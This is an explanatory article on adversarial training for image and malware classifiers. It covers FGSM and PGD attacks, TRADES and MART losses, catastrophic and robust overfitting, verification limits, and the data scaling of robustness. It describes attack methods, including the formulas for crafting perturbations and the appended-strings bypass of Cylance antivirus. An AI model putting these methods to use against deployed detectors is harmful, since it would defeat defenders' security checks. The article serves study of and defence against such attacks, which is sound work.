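# Training classifiers on adversarial and random inputs: how the defence works and what it guarantees

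## Why a classifier is hardened by training rather than by code review

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. A spam filter sorts e-mail into wanted and unwanted, a malware detector sorts files into malicious and benign, and a car's vision system may sort photographs of road signs by type. To build a modern classifier, programmers write a general procedure containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm then sets the weights from labelled examples, so the programmers do not write the classification rules themselves.

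Classifiers can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail badly on inputs that someone has altered to cause an error. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a guide to attacks and defences from the US standards institute NIST, traces early known cases to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that such inputs exist for the simple classifiers used in spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks, now the most common kind of classifier for images. The usual response is to train the classifier further, with hostile or random inputs added to the data. Editing the code, as a software engineer would to fix a security flaw, does not work here because a classifier's behaviour is stored in the numbers it learns during training.

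### What training leaves behind

An image classifier's input, *x*, is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A typical neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, replaces negative sums with zero, and passes the results to another layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network's prediction, *f*(*x*), is the class with the highest score.

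Training usually starts from random weights. For a labelled example (*x*, *y*), the algorithm computes a loss *L*(θ, *x*, *y*), where θ stands for all the weights together. The loss is large when the correct class *y* gets a low score. The algorithm then works out the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇<sub>θ</sub> *L*(θ, *x*, *y*)

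Here η is the step size. After many passes through the examples, the weights give a low average loss on the training data. Nobody programs in facts about the classes, such as that a stop sign has eight sides.

A reviewer can read the code that does this arithmetic. It is often short, and the same code could run a sign classifier or a tumour classifier. Reading it can catch ordinary bugs, which machine-learning programs contain too. *Summoning Demons*, a paper on such bugs, describes a memory error that could let an attacker corrupt a program's whole table of input data. But code without bugs still computes exactly what the weights specify, and the weights are much harder to read. Each weight is used for nearly every input, and its effect depends on which sums came out negative and became zero, which in turn depends on the input and the other weights. With *n* such sums there are up to 2<sup>*n*</sup>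 patterns of zeros, and the network reduces to a different linear formula for each.

Anyone can run the network on an input and see its prediction, but reviewing its code doesn't show how the prediction changes near that input or what it will be on an untested one. The points where the predicted class changes form the decision boundary. At a US workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University explained that it is very hard to reason about whether these boundaries are valid, or to guarantee anything about them.

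### Attackers, and how to measure their success

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong, usually by a change too small to alter its true label. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look the same to a person. One has a small, precise perturbation added, and a neural network classified it as a yield sign.

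Finding such a perturbation takes much the same calculus as training, but the attacker differentiates the error with respect to the input and leaves the weights unchanged, as Nicolas Papernot explained at the National Academies workshop. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) as large as possible, where δ must belong to a set *S* of permitted changes, called the perturbation set. For images, *S* commonly allows every pixel to change by at most 8/255 of its range. Some limit is necessary because an attacker could otherwise paint a real yield sign over the stop sign, and "yield" would then be the correct label.

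An altered malware file only has to run and still do its damage, however different it looks. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that it could get malicious files past the Cylance antivirus product, which used a neural network, by appending certain strings of text from a video game, without rewriting the program itself. The CERT Coordination Center's public vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a reported success rate of about 85% of the malicious files tried, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. SC Media reported that the strings raised the score of one version of the hacking tool Mimikatz from −852 to +999 on Cylance's scale, which runs from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign).

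Besides the perturbation set, a threat model specifies what the attacker knows and how often he may query the classifier. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and, in current usage, the defence in place. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a full set of scores or just the predicted class. This restriction protects the classifier less than it seems to, because he can estimate gradients from the outputs, and according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. He can also train a substitute model, attack that, and submit the resulting adversarial examples to the target, since such examples often transfer from one model to another.

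Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Suppose a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack finds permitted changes that make it misclassify 400 of those. Clean accuracy is 94% and robust accuracy is 54%. If a better attack makes it misclassify 100 more, robust accuracy drops to 44%, although the classifier has not changed. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack.

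Papernot complained at the workshop that machine-learning researchers mostly measure the average case, while security depends on the worst case. Ordinary training has the same bias. It lowers the average loss on the training examples, and a rare, carefully placed error near one of them does not raise that loss.

### Three kinds of added training input

A classifier learns its behaviour from examples, so the natural way to change that behaviour is to change the examples. At each step, adversarial training runs an attack against the current model to alter the training inputs, then trains the model on them with their correct labels, so that an altered stop sign is still labelled a stop sign. The aim is to make the model resist the worst change that the attack can find around each training example.

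Noise augmentation takes less compute because the developer adds random noise to real inputs, keeping their labels, without searching for the changes that fool the network. The network therefore trains on typical small changes, and rarely on the particular one an attacker would pick.

Training on random inputs addresses a different weakness. A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to assign every input to one of them, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Papernot noted that a large part of the space of possible inputs usually goes unmodelled, and that a query from there may get an essentially random answer. The added training inputs belong to no class (pure noise, for instance), and the aim is for the classifier to be unsure of them or to reject them. This resembles fuzz testing in software engineering, in which testers feed a program random data to make it crash.

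There is little reason to expect one of these to give the benefits of the others. A network could be suitably unsure about pure noise and still read a slightly altered stop sign as a yield sign, since the altered photograph looks nothing like noise.

### Repairing a program and retraining a classifier

In one ordinary kind of security bug, a program copies a user's name into a 64-byte space without checking its length, and an attacker who sends a longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory. A reviewer can find the line that does the copying and add a check before it that rejects any name too long to fit. A second reviewer can confirm by reading the check that it rejects every such name, including names nobody has tried. Reviewers miss many bugs, so ordinary software is still not secure, but a known bug can be traced to a specific place in the code, and reviewers can show by reasoning that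 the repair works.

Cylance had no such line to fix. It told the CERT Coordination Center that it had added controls to the part of the product that reads files, to catch tampering, strengthened the model against features that carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. A reviewer could inspect the added controls, which are ordinary code, but the other two measures changed the model. The center expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar tricks more laborious, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" still allowed an attacker to deceive the model. It thought so because the model resembled vision networks that others had already deceived, and it said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes deception harder. Its conclusion was therefore an informed guess, which nobody could confirm or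 refute by reading the patch.

In a separate notice on models trained by gradient descent, the CERT Coordination Center attributes the vulnerability to the algorithm itself and warns that an adversary who can interact with such a model can always fool it. The warning is fair for networks in ordinary use but too strong as a universal claim, because for some small networks one can prove that no change within a given set alters the prediction.

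Retraining also has side effects that a one-line repair can avoid. A gradient step that lowers the loss on altered stop signs can change every weight in the network, including those used to classify yield signs. Comparing the old and new weights shows a very long list of small changes. *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a study by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security with the Fraunhofer institutes AISEC and IAIS and the testing company TÜViT, concludes that any update to a model in the field counts as the deployment of a new model, since retraining may introduce new vulnerabilities. It adds that software testing methods do not carry over directly.

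### Testing and verification

Developers have no line of code to inspect, so they must rely on testing and verification for evidence. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot distinguish the two as engineers do in other fields. Testing means running the system under various conditions and watching for defects, while verification means making a convincing case that it will behave properly across a wide range of situations.

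A tester who finds *n* inputs that cause a classifier to fail knows that at least *n* exist. Security requires knowing that there are at most *n*, which no number of successful tests can establish. A model may withstand a quick attack and still fail under a slower one that searches more thoroughly.

Testers also cannot try every altered image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each value can move up or down by as much as 8 steps out of 255, it has 17 possible settings, so one photograph has 17<sup>3072</sup> altered versions, or roughly 10<sup>3780</sup>. The number is somewhat lower if some pixels are already close to black or white.

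Verification covers all of these at once by analysing the network's arithmetic. Branch and bound, one family of methods, first computes rough limits on how far the scores can move within the perturbation set. If those limits do not show whether the classification can change, the method takes one of the sums that may or may not become zero, splits the problem into those two cases, and recomputes the limits for each. Every split can double the work. The Federal Office for Information Security put the practical ceiling for complete verification in 2022 at about six layers and 10,000 neurons (the units that compute the sums), or about 100,000 neurons for networks trained specially to make verification easier.

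A looser approach is faster but inexact. Kolter's team replaced each zeroing step with a simpler region that contains all its possible results, and checked the worst point in the enlarged region. If that point is safe, so is every other point in the region. If it is unsafe, the network may still be safe, because real inputs may be unable to reach that point. The team trained networks to do well on this pessimistic measure, which took about 50 times as much computation as normal training. On CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, Kolter reported a provable accuracy of about 46%, and he acknowledged that the gap in accuracy on complex data remained large.

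Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out that even a successful proof shows only that the predicted class stays constant in a chosen neighbourhood of a chosen input. Each new input needs its own proof. The defender also chooses the neighbourhood, so an attacker may find a change that falls outside it but leaves the true class the same. I would add that a constant prediction can still be wrong, since a network that classifies a stop sign as a yield sign throughout the neighbourhood passes the check.

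### Official guidance

NIST names three classes of defence against altered inputs that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing (which derives a guarantee from a classifier's outputs under random noise) and formal verification. According to NIST, adversarial training produces more resilient models when it uses stronger attacks, but it usually reduces accuracy on clean data and requires a lot of computation. Apostol Vassilev of NIST has told organisations that they cannot maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness, and must set priorities according to how the model will be used.

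Modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs of security, but NIST says that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Many defences are used because they appear to work, and new attacks may defeat them. NIST does describe randomized smoothing as provable, but that proof covers only changes up to a certain size, and a real attacker may make larger ones.

The Federal Office for Information Security calls adversarial training the "most feasible defense" against such attacks and advises developers to consider it for every model exposed to outside inputs, but says it does not give absolute protection. Training against changes measured in one way can leave a model open to changes measured in another. If the permitted changes are too large, an altered input may resemble a real member of a different class, which lowers accuracy. The office also recommends random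 transformations of the training data because they require few resources, but does not consider them secure against white-box attackers. It wants developers to measure robustness regularly, for example with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on image classifiers, and to reassess the defences whenever they retrain the model.

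## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers the loss at each training example, whereas adversarial training lowers the highest loss that an attacker could cause by altering the example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this aim as a single objective, which later papers have generally adopted:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>δ ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

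The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For one labelled image and fixed weights θ, the inner max is the highest loss that any change δ in the perturbation set *S* can cause, and finding it is the attacker's problem. E averages these worst losses over the data, and min selects the weights that make the average as low as possible, which is the defender's problem. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them from 1939.

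A good enough solution would give a guarantee. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the worst loss around an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every permitted change, so the network classifies every permitted version of the image correctly. But the loss has many separate peaks as the input varies, and finding the highest one exactly takes too much computation except in small networks, so in practice training uses an attack to estimate it.

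Training then alternates between the two parts. The algorithm takes a small batch of training images, freezes the weights, and runs an attack that finds a perturbation δ for each image. It then freezes the perturbations and updates the weights by the ordinary rule, using the altered images with their original labels:

θ ← θ − η ∇<sub>θ</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)

Training updates the model's weights after each batch, so the attack has to compute new perturbations for the next one. Each image therefore gets a new perturbation in every epoch (one pass through the training data).

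The update holds δ fixed, even though the worst change depends on the weights. By Danskin's theorem, a small step down this gradient still lowers the worst-case loss if δ is the worst change and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds here, since the attack only approximates the worst change and zeroing negative sums puts corners in the loss. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead and found that the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

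### The one-step attack

The cheapest useful attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They replaced the loss near *x* with a straight-line approximation. Write *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that *g<sub>i</sub>* is how fast the loss rises as brightness value *i* rises. For a small change δ,

*L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ≈ *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *g<sub>i</sub>* δ<sub>*i*</sub>

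Suppose that the attacker may move each value by at most ε. Each term of the sum involves only its own δ<sub>*i*</sub>, so he can maximise the terms separately: he moves a value up by ε where *g<sub>i</sub>* is positive and down by ε where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

The predicted rise in loss is ε Σ|*g<sub>i</sub>*|. If there are *n* input values and the average of |*g<sub>i</sub>*| is *m*, the rise is ε*mn*, which grows with *n* even though no single value changes by more than ε. In a small photograph with 3,072 brightness values, the attack raises the loss slightly through each one. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why changes too small to notice can change a prediction.

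For logistic regression, a very simple classifier with two classes, FGSM is exact. The classifier computes one score, *w* · *x* + *b*, and predicts a class from its sign. With *y* equal to +1 or −1, the worst permitted change lowers *y*(*w* · *x* + *b*) by exactly ε‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub>, where ‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute weights. The inner maximum therefore has a formula:

max<sub>δ</sub> *L* = log(1 + exp(ε‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub> − *y*(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

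For logistic regression, a developer can minimise the worst-case loss directly, without running any attack. An ordinarily trained logistic regression model had a 1.6% error rate when telling handwritten 3s from 7s, but a 99% error rate after the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moved each pixel by a quarter of its range.

In a neural network the slope changes as the input moves, so FGSM, which uses only the slope at the starting point, is approximate. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. They recomputed the FGSM images as the weights changed. Error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured this with the same one-step attack they had used in training, which turned out to matter a good deal.

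### The many-step attack

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each new position:

*x*<sup>*t*+1</sup> = Π( *x*<sup>*t*</sup> + α · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L*(θ, *x*<sup>*t*</sup>, *y*)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns any value that has strayed too far to the nearest permitted one. When the limit is ε for each brightness value, the projection is simple clipping:

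Π(*z*)<sub>*i*</sub> = max( *x<sub>i</sub>* − ε, min( *x<sub>i</sub>* + ε, *z<sub>i</sub>* ) )

The attack also has to keep each pixel value within the image's range of 0 to 255. The method's name includes "descent" because it minimizes the negative of the loss, which is the same as maximizing the loss.

If a pixel has the value 100 and the attack has a limit of 8 and a step size of 2, the pixel can range from 92 to 108. The attack first moves it to a random point in that range, say 103. If brightening the pixel increases the loss at each of the next three steps, the first step takes it to 105 and the second to 107. The third would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. It stays there until its gradient changes sign, which can happen because the other pixels are changing too. The next step would then take it down to 106. FGSM would have moved the pixel from 100 to 108 in one step,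 using only the gradient at the original image.

Mądry and colleagues used these settings, with seven steps, to train on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum loss, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each image they examined. The runs ended at many different points but with similar losses and no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that the runs could have missed an isolated, much higher maximum.

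The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% when the same attack ran for 20 steps. Testing with the seven-step attack therefore overestimated the network's robustness by about four points, even though the training had worked.

### TRADES and MART

The objective above trains only on attacked images, and clean images count only indirectly. TRADES, a loss that Hongyang Zhang and five co-authors introduced in 2019, gives the two goals separate terms. It starts from an identity. Robust error, the share of images that the attacker can get misclassified, is the sum of two parts:

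robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that some permitted change would move across the decision boundary. In the earlier example, the network misclassified 60 of the 1,000 test images from the start and the attack flipped 400 more, so the 46% robust error under that attack consists of 6% natural error and 40% boundary error.

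Gradient descent cannot work on these counts directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves a count where it was. TRADES uses a smooth stand-in for each:

*L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + β · max<sub>δ ∈ *S*</sub> KL( *p*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* + δ) )

Here *p*(*x*) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image and *p*(*x* + δ) the list for the altered one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* log(*p<sub>k</sub>*/*q<sub>k</sub>*), is zero when the lists agree and grows as they differ more. The first term stands in for natural error and the second for boundary error, and β sets the weight of the second. A larger β usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used β = 5 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

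Suppose there are two classes and the attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6, so the prediction is still correct. The first term is −log 0.9, or 0.105, and the divergence is 0.226, so the total is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.24 with β = 5. With the larger weight, training puts much more emphasis on giving the altered image the same probabilities as the clean one.

The second term does not use the label *y*, so a network that gave every image the same probabilities would bring it to zero. Only the first term prevents this useless solution. The attack now maximises the divergence. It starts from a random point near the clean image, because at the clean image itself the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is therefore zero.

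MART is a variant that concentrates on images that are already hard for the network. As *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it, MART adds to the cross-entropy loss on the attacked image the same kind of divergence multiplied by one minus the probability the network gives the correct class on the clean image. If that probability is 0.9, the divergence is multiplied by 0.1, and if it is 0.2, the divergence is multiplied by 0.8.

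### The cost of the inner attack

Bartoldson and colleagues counted the arithmetic in one training iteration in units of a forward pass, which is one run of the network on its input. An ordinary iteration takes about 3 units, 1 for the forward pass and about 2 for the backward pass that computes the gradient.

An adversarial iteration with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary iteration. If a forward pass is 1 unit, each PGD step takes about 2 units, because it needs a forward pass and a backward pass that skips the gradient for the weights. The ten steps therefore take 20 units, and one more forward pass computes the clean probabilities that the attack compares against. To update the weights, the algorithm runs the network on the clean and the altered image (2 units) and then computes the gradient through both (4 units). The total is 27 units,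 compared with 3 for an ordinary iteration. Ten-step PGD with plain cross-entropy would take 23 units, so the attack accounts for most of the computation in either case.

This is why developers keep looking for training attacks that need less computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) estimate in *Fast is better than free* that an epoch of one-step training takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods on CIFAR-10. A full training run took 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954 seconds with PGD.

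### How training on cheap attacks goes wrong

The weights affect both sides of the min-max objective: they determine how the network classifies an altered image, and they also determine the gradient that the attack follows. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that one-step training can therefore reach a low loss in two very different ways. In the intended solution, no permitted change causes a high loss. In the other, which they call degenerate, harmful changes still exist but the slope at the image no longer points towards them, so the one-step attack misses:

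*L*(θ, *x* + δ<sub>FGSM</sub>, *y*) ≪ max<sub>δ ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)

In the earlier example, the pixel has the value 100. Suppose that the network errs when the pixel reaches 108. Training could fix the error, or it could distort the loss in a small region around 100 so that the loss there appears to rise as the pixel gets darker. FGSM then moves the pixel to 92, where the network is correct, so the training loss is low even though the error at 108 remains. An attacker who first moves the pixel to 103 is outside that region and can follow the slope of the loss to 108.

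Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in a network that two of them, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had earlier trained with Samy Bengio against a one-step attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack produced 26.6% error on this network and 69.6% on an ordinary network of the same design, and the two did equally well on clean images. But when Tramèr's team took a small random step before the gradient step, keeping the total change within the same limit, the trained network's error rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps produced only 58.3% error, so the network's gradient at the original image had become less useful for the first step than a random direction.

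The trained network's gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), which suggests that training had not simply flattened the loss near each image, a change that would have been a kind of real robustness. Altered images made by attacking the trained network were also less effective than usual against other, undefended networks, so training had weakened the attack itself.

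Their remedy was to take some of the altered images from other, fixed networks, computed in advance. The network in training has no influence on those images, so it cannot weaken them. This helped against attackers who craft their images on a different model, and the worst error under such attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. It gave no such protection against an attacker who can compute gradients on the defended network itself, and the error under multi-step attacks stayed about the same. Training on precomputed attacks fails for a simpler reason than training on one-step attacks does. Precomputed attacks target the weak points of another network, and as training changes the defended network's weights, new weak points appear that those attacks don't cover.

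Wong and colleagues nevertheless got one-step training to work by starting the attack from a random point, as PGD does. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with several attacks, all limited to 8/255, and tested each trained network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
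| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

Wong and colleagues suggest that the two rows with zero have the same cause. A full step from the clean image moves our pixel to 92 or 108 (or leaves it at 100 if its gradient is exactly zero). A step of 16 from anywhere in the permitted range, followed by clipping, also always ends at 92 or 108. The network can fit itself to these few values because it never trains on the others in the range. With a random start and a step of 10, it also trains on intermediate values, since a pixel that begins at 94, for example, can end at 104.

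This failure is called catastrophic overfitting because it comes suddenly. Within a short stretch of training, accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on the training images. It differs from ordinary overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack, in this case FGSM. In the paper's example run, accuracy against FGSM jumped around epoch 13 on both training and test images, just as accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed.

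The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, so it does not directly push the weights toward this outcome. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) proposes that the weights drift there, and that training does not pull them back because the loss hardly changes. Pan trained a network with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. In one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. He then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, although 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Pan's argument is informal and his runs are few, but the measurement fits what Tramèr and colleagues predicted.

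A random start reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't remove it. Over three runs, Pan and Yao measured an average accuracy of 43.1% for Wong's method under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so results vary considerably between runs. Newer one-step methods are steadier, and the best reached about 50% in under half of PGD's training time. PGD scored 44.3%, or 50.5% with a running average of the weights. One-step training can therefore match PGD on this dataset, provided that someone tests the model with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

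### What a low training loss shows

The attack in the training loop finds some permitted change, and the loss there can never exceed the loss at the worst one:

*L*(θ, *x* + δ<sub>attack</sub>, *y*) ≤ max<sub>δ ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the altered images that the attack finds, but security depends on the highest loss that any change within the allowed limit could cause. A low training loss shows only that this particular attack, run against the model's weights at the time, failed to find a damaging change to these training images. A damaging change within the limit may still exist, and the result gives no information about larger changes. It also may not carry over to new images, on which robust accuracy is often much lower.

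Developers therefore run a stronger attack on held-out images during training. Wong and colleagues rescued some of their failing runs by stopping when accuracy under PGD began to drop. For the run whose attack started from the clean image, this raised accuracy from 0% to 38.86%. But the check must be strong enough. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under a three-step attack with small steps climbed to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. In another of his runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images although the network was no longer robust on the test set.

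On very small networks, an exact solver can measure how often an attack misses a harmful change. Wong and colleagues trained two such networks on MNIST, one with PGD and one with FGSM from a random start, and used a solver to count the test images for which no harmful change existed. With a limit of 0.1 of the pixel range, the PGD-trained network withstood 50 steps of PGD from ten starts on 97.66% of the images, but the solver confirmed that no harmful change existed for only 96.7%. The attack had therefore missed a harmful change on about one image in a hundred. At the limit of 0.3 used in training, the calculation was too large to finish.

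## What more data and larger models add

An adversarially trained network can withstand almost every attack on its training images but only about half of the attacks on new images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a large network with PGD on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all of them correctly under attack. On the test images, its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the same method gave about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images.

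More training images and larger networks both improve robustness, and most of the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2021 has come from them. But the gains per unit of computation are getting small.

### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the cause in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, made by adding random noise to the centre of its class. One class is centred on θ\* and the other on −θ\*, where a typical entry of θ\* has size 1. The noise in each entry has a large standard deviation σ, proportional to *d*<sup>1/4</sup>. A simple learner flips the sign of the examples from the second class, averages all *n* examples into a list *w*, and classifies a new input *x* by the sign of *w* · *x*.

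One example is enough for ordinary accuracy, because the noise mostly cancels when the *d* products are added up. An attacker can stop it from cancelling. As with logistic regression, the worst permitted change lowers the correct class's score by ε‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub>, which adds up the absolute values of the entries of *w*, including their noise.

When *d* = 10,000, the centres have entries of ±1, and σ = 5, a classifier trained on one example gives new inputs scores that average 10,000 and vary by about 2,500. The score therefore almost always has the right sign. But the entries of *w* have an average absolute size of about 4, so an attacker with ε = 0.25 can lower the score by about 10,200, which makes the classifier wrong about half the time. Averaging four examples halves the noise in *w*. The same attack then lowers the score by about 5,400, and the classifier is nearly always right even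 under attack.

In general the noise in *w* is σ/√*n*, so *n* must grow in proportion to ε²σ², which is ε²√*d* here, to keep the attack harmless. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. Any classifier trained on fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d* examples has a robust error near 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. The proof relies on the fact that a few examples give only a faint estimate of the class centres. The attacker subtracts that estimate from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other, so that no classifier trained only on those examples can tell the classes apart.

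The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows, not how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need (in the example above, four inputs were enough). The result also depends on the kind of data. If every entry is either +1 or −1, the classifier can first round each entry to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough again. A similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, where images are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

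The best direct evidence comes from SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on increasingly large subsets of it, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

Training for longer on the same images can make a network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked accuracy on PGD-attacked test images throughout training. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then declined while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it also affects networks trained on many-step attacks.

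| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Stopping training early recovers the lost robust accuracy. This changed how researchers should interpret several earlier advances, including TRADES, whose reported robust accuracy of 56.6% came from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped early and tested with the same network design and attack, reached 57.7%. Developers can choose the stopping point without the test set, since using 1,000 held-out training images to choose it gave a network within 0.2 points of the best one.

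Larger networks also overfit, but their best and final robust accuracy were both higher. Penalizing large weights, blanking out squares of the image, and blending pairs of images did not meaningfully improve on early stopping. Only adding more data clearly did. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised a small network's robust accuracy with early stopping from 53.3% to 59.8%.

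### Generated images

Suitable extra photographs are hard to find for most datasets, so researchers began to generate them. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used a diffusion model, which learns from existing images how to turn random noise into new images step by step. They mixed a million generated images with the 50,000 originals of CIFAR-10 and varied the proportions. The best mixture raised robust accuracy by 6.29 percentage points over the originals alone, though adding 500,000 real photographs gave better results.

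Largely the same team then increased the number of generated images to 100 million. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 66.10% on CIFAR-10, almost nine points above the previous best, and 33.49% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The gain depended on the type of generator. StyleGAN2, an older kind, added only 3.73 points in their comparison. Training on a million images from the diffusion model alone worked better than training on the original images alone.

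This is surprising, because the generator was trained only on the original images. Gowal and colleagues suggest that it produces many more good and varied images than the original set contains. That would fit the pattern of robust overfitting, because a network that keeps receiving new images has less chance to overfit to particular ones. But the generated images have to be realistic. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) raised the record to 70.69% with images from a better generator.

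### A formula for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how much further this approach could go by training eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images had seven levels of quality, measured by FID, a score for how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. A perfect match scores 0, and their generators scored from 35.54 down to 1.65. The networks trained on almost every image only once, so the results reflect the value of new images rather than repeated ones.

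They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. With *N* for the number of weights, *D* for the number of training images and *F* for the FID, it comes to

loss = 6.69 / *N*<sup>0.24</sup> + 9.89 (1 + *F*)<sup>−0.28</sup> / *D*<sup>0.23</sup> + 0.48 (1 + *F*)<sup>0.16</sup>

A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. Only better images can reduce the third. Poor images also make the second term smaller, so adding more of them helps less. The formula predicted the losses well for two generators that the team had not used to fit it.

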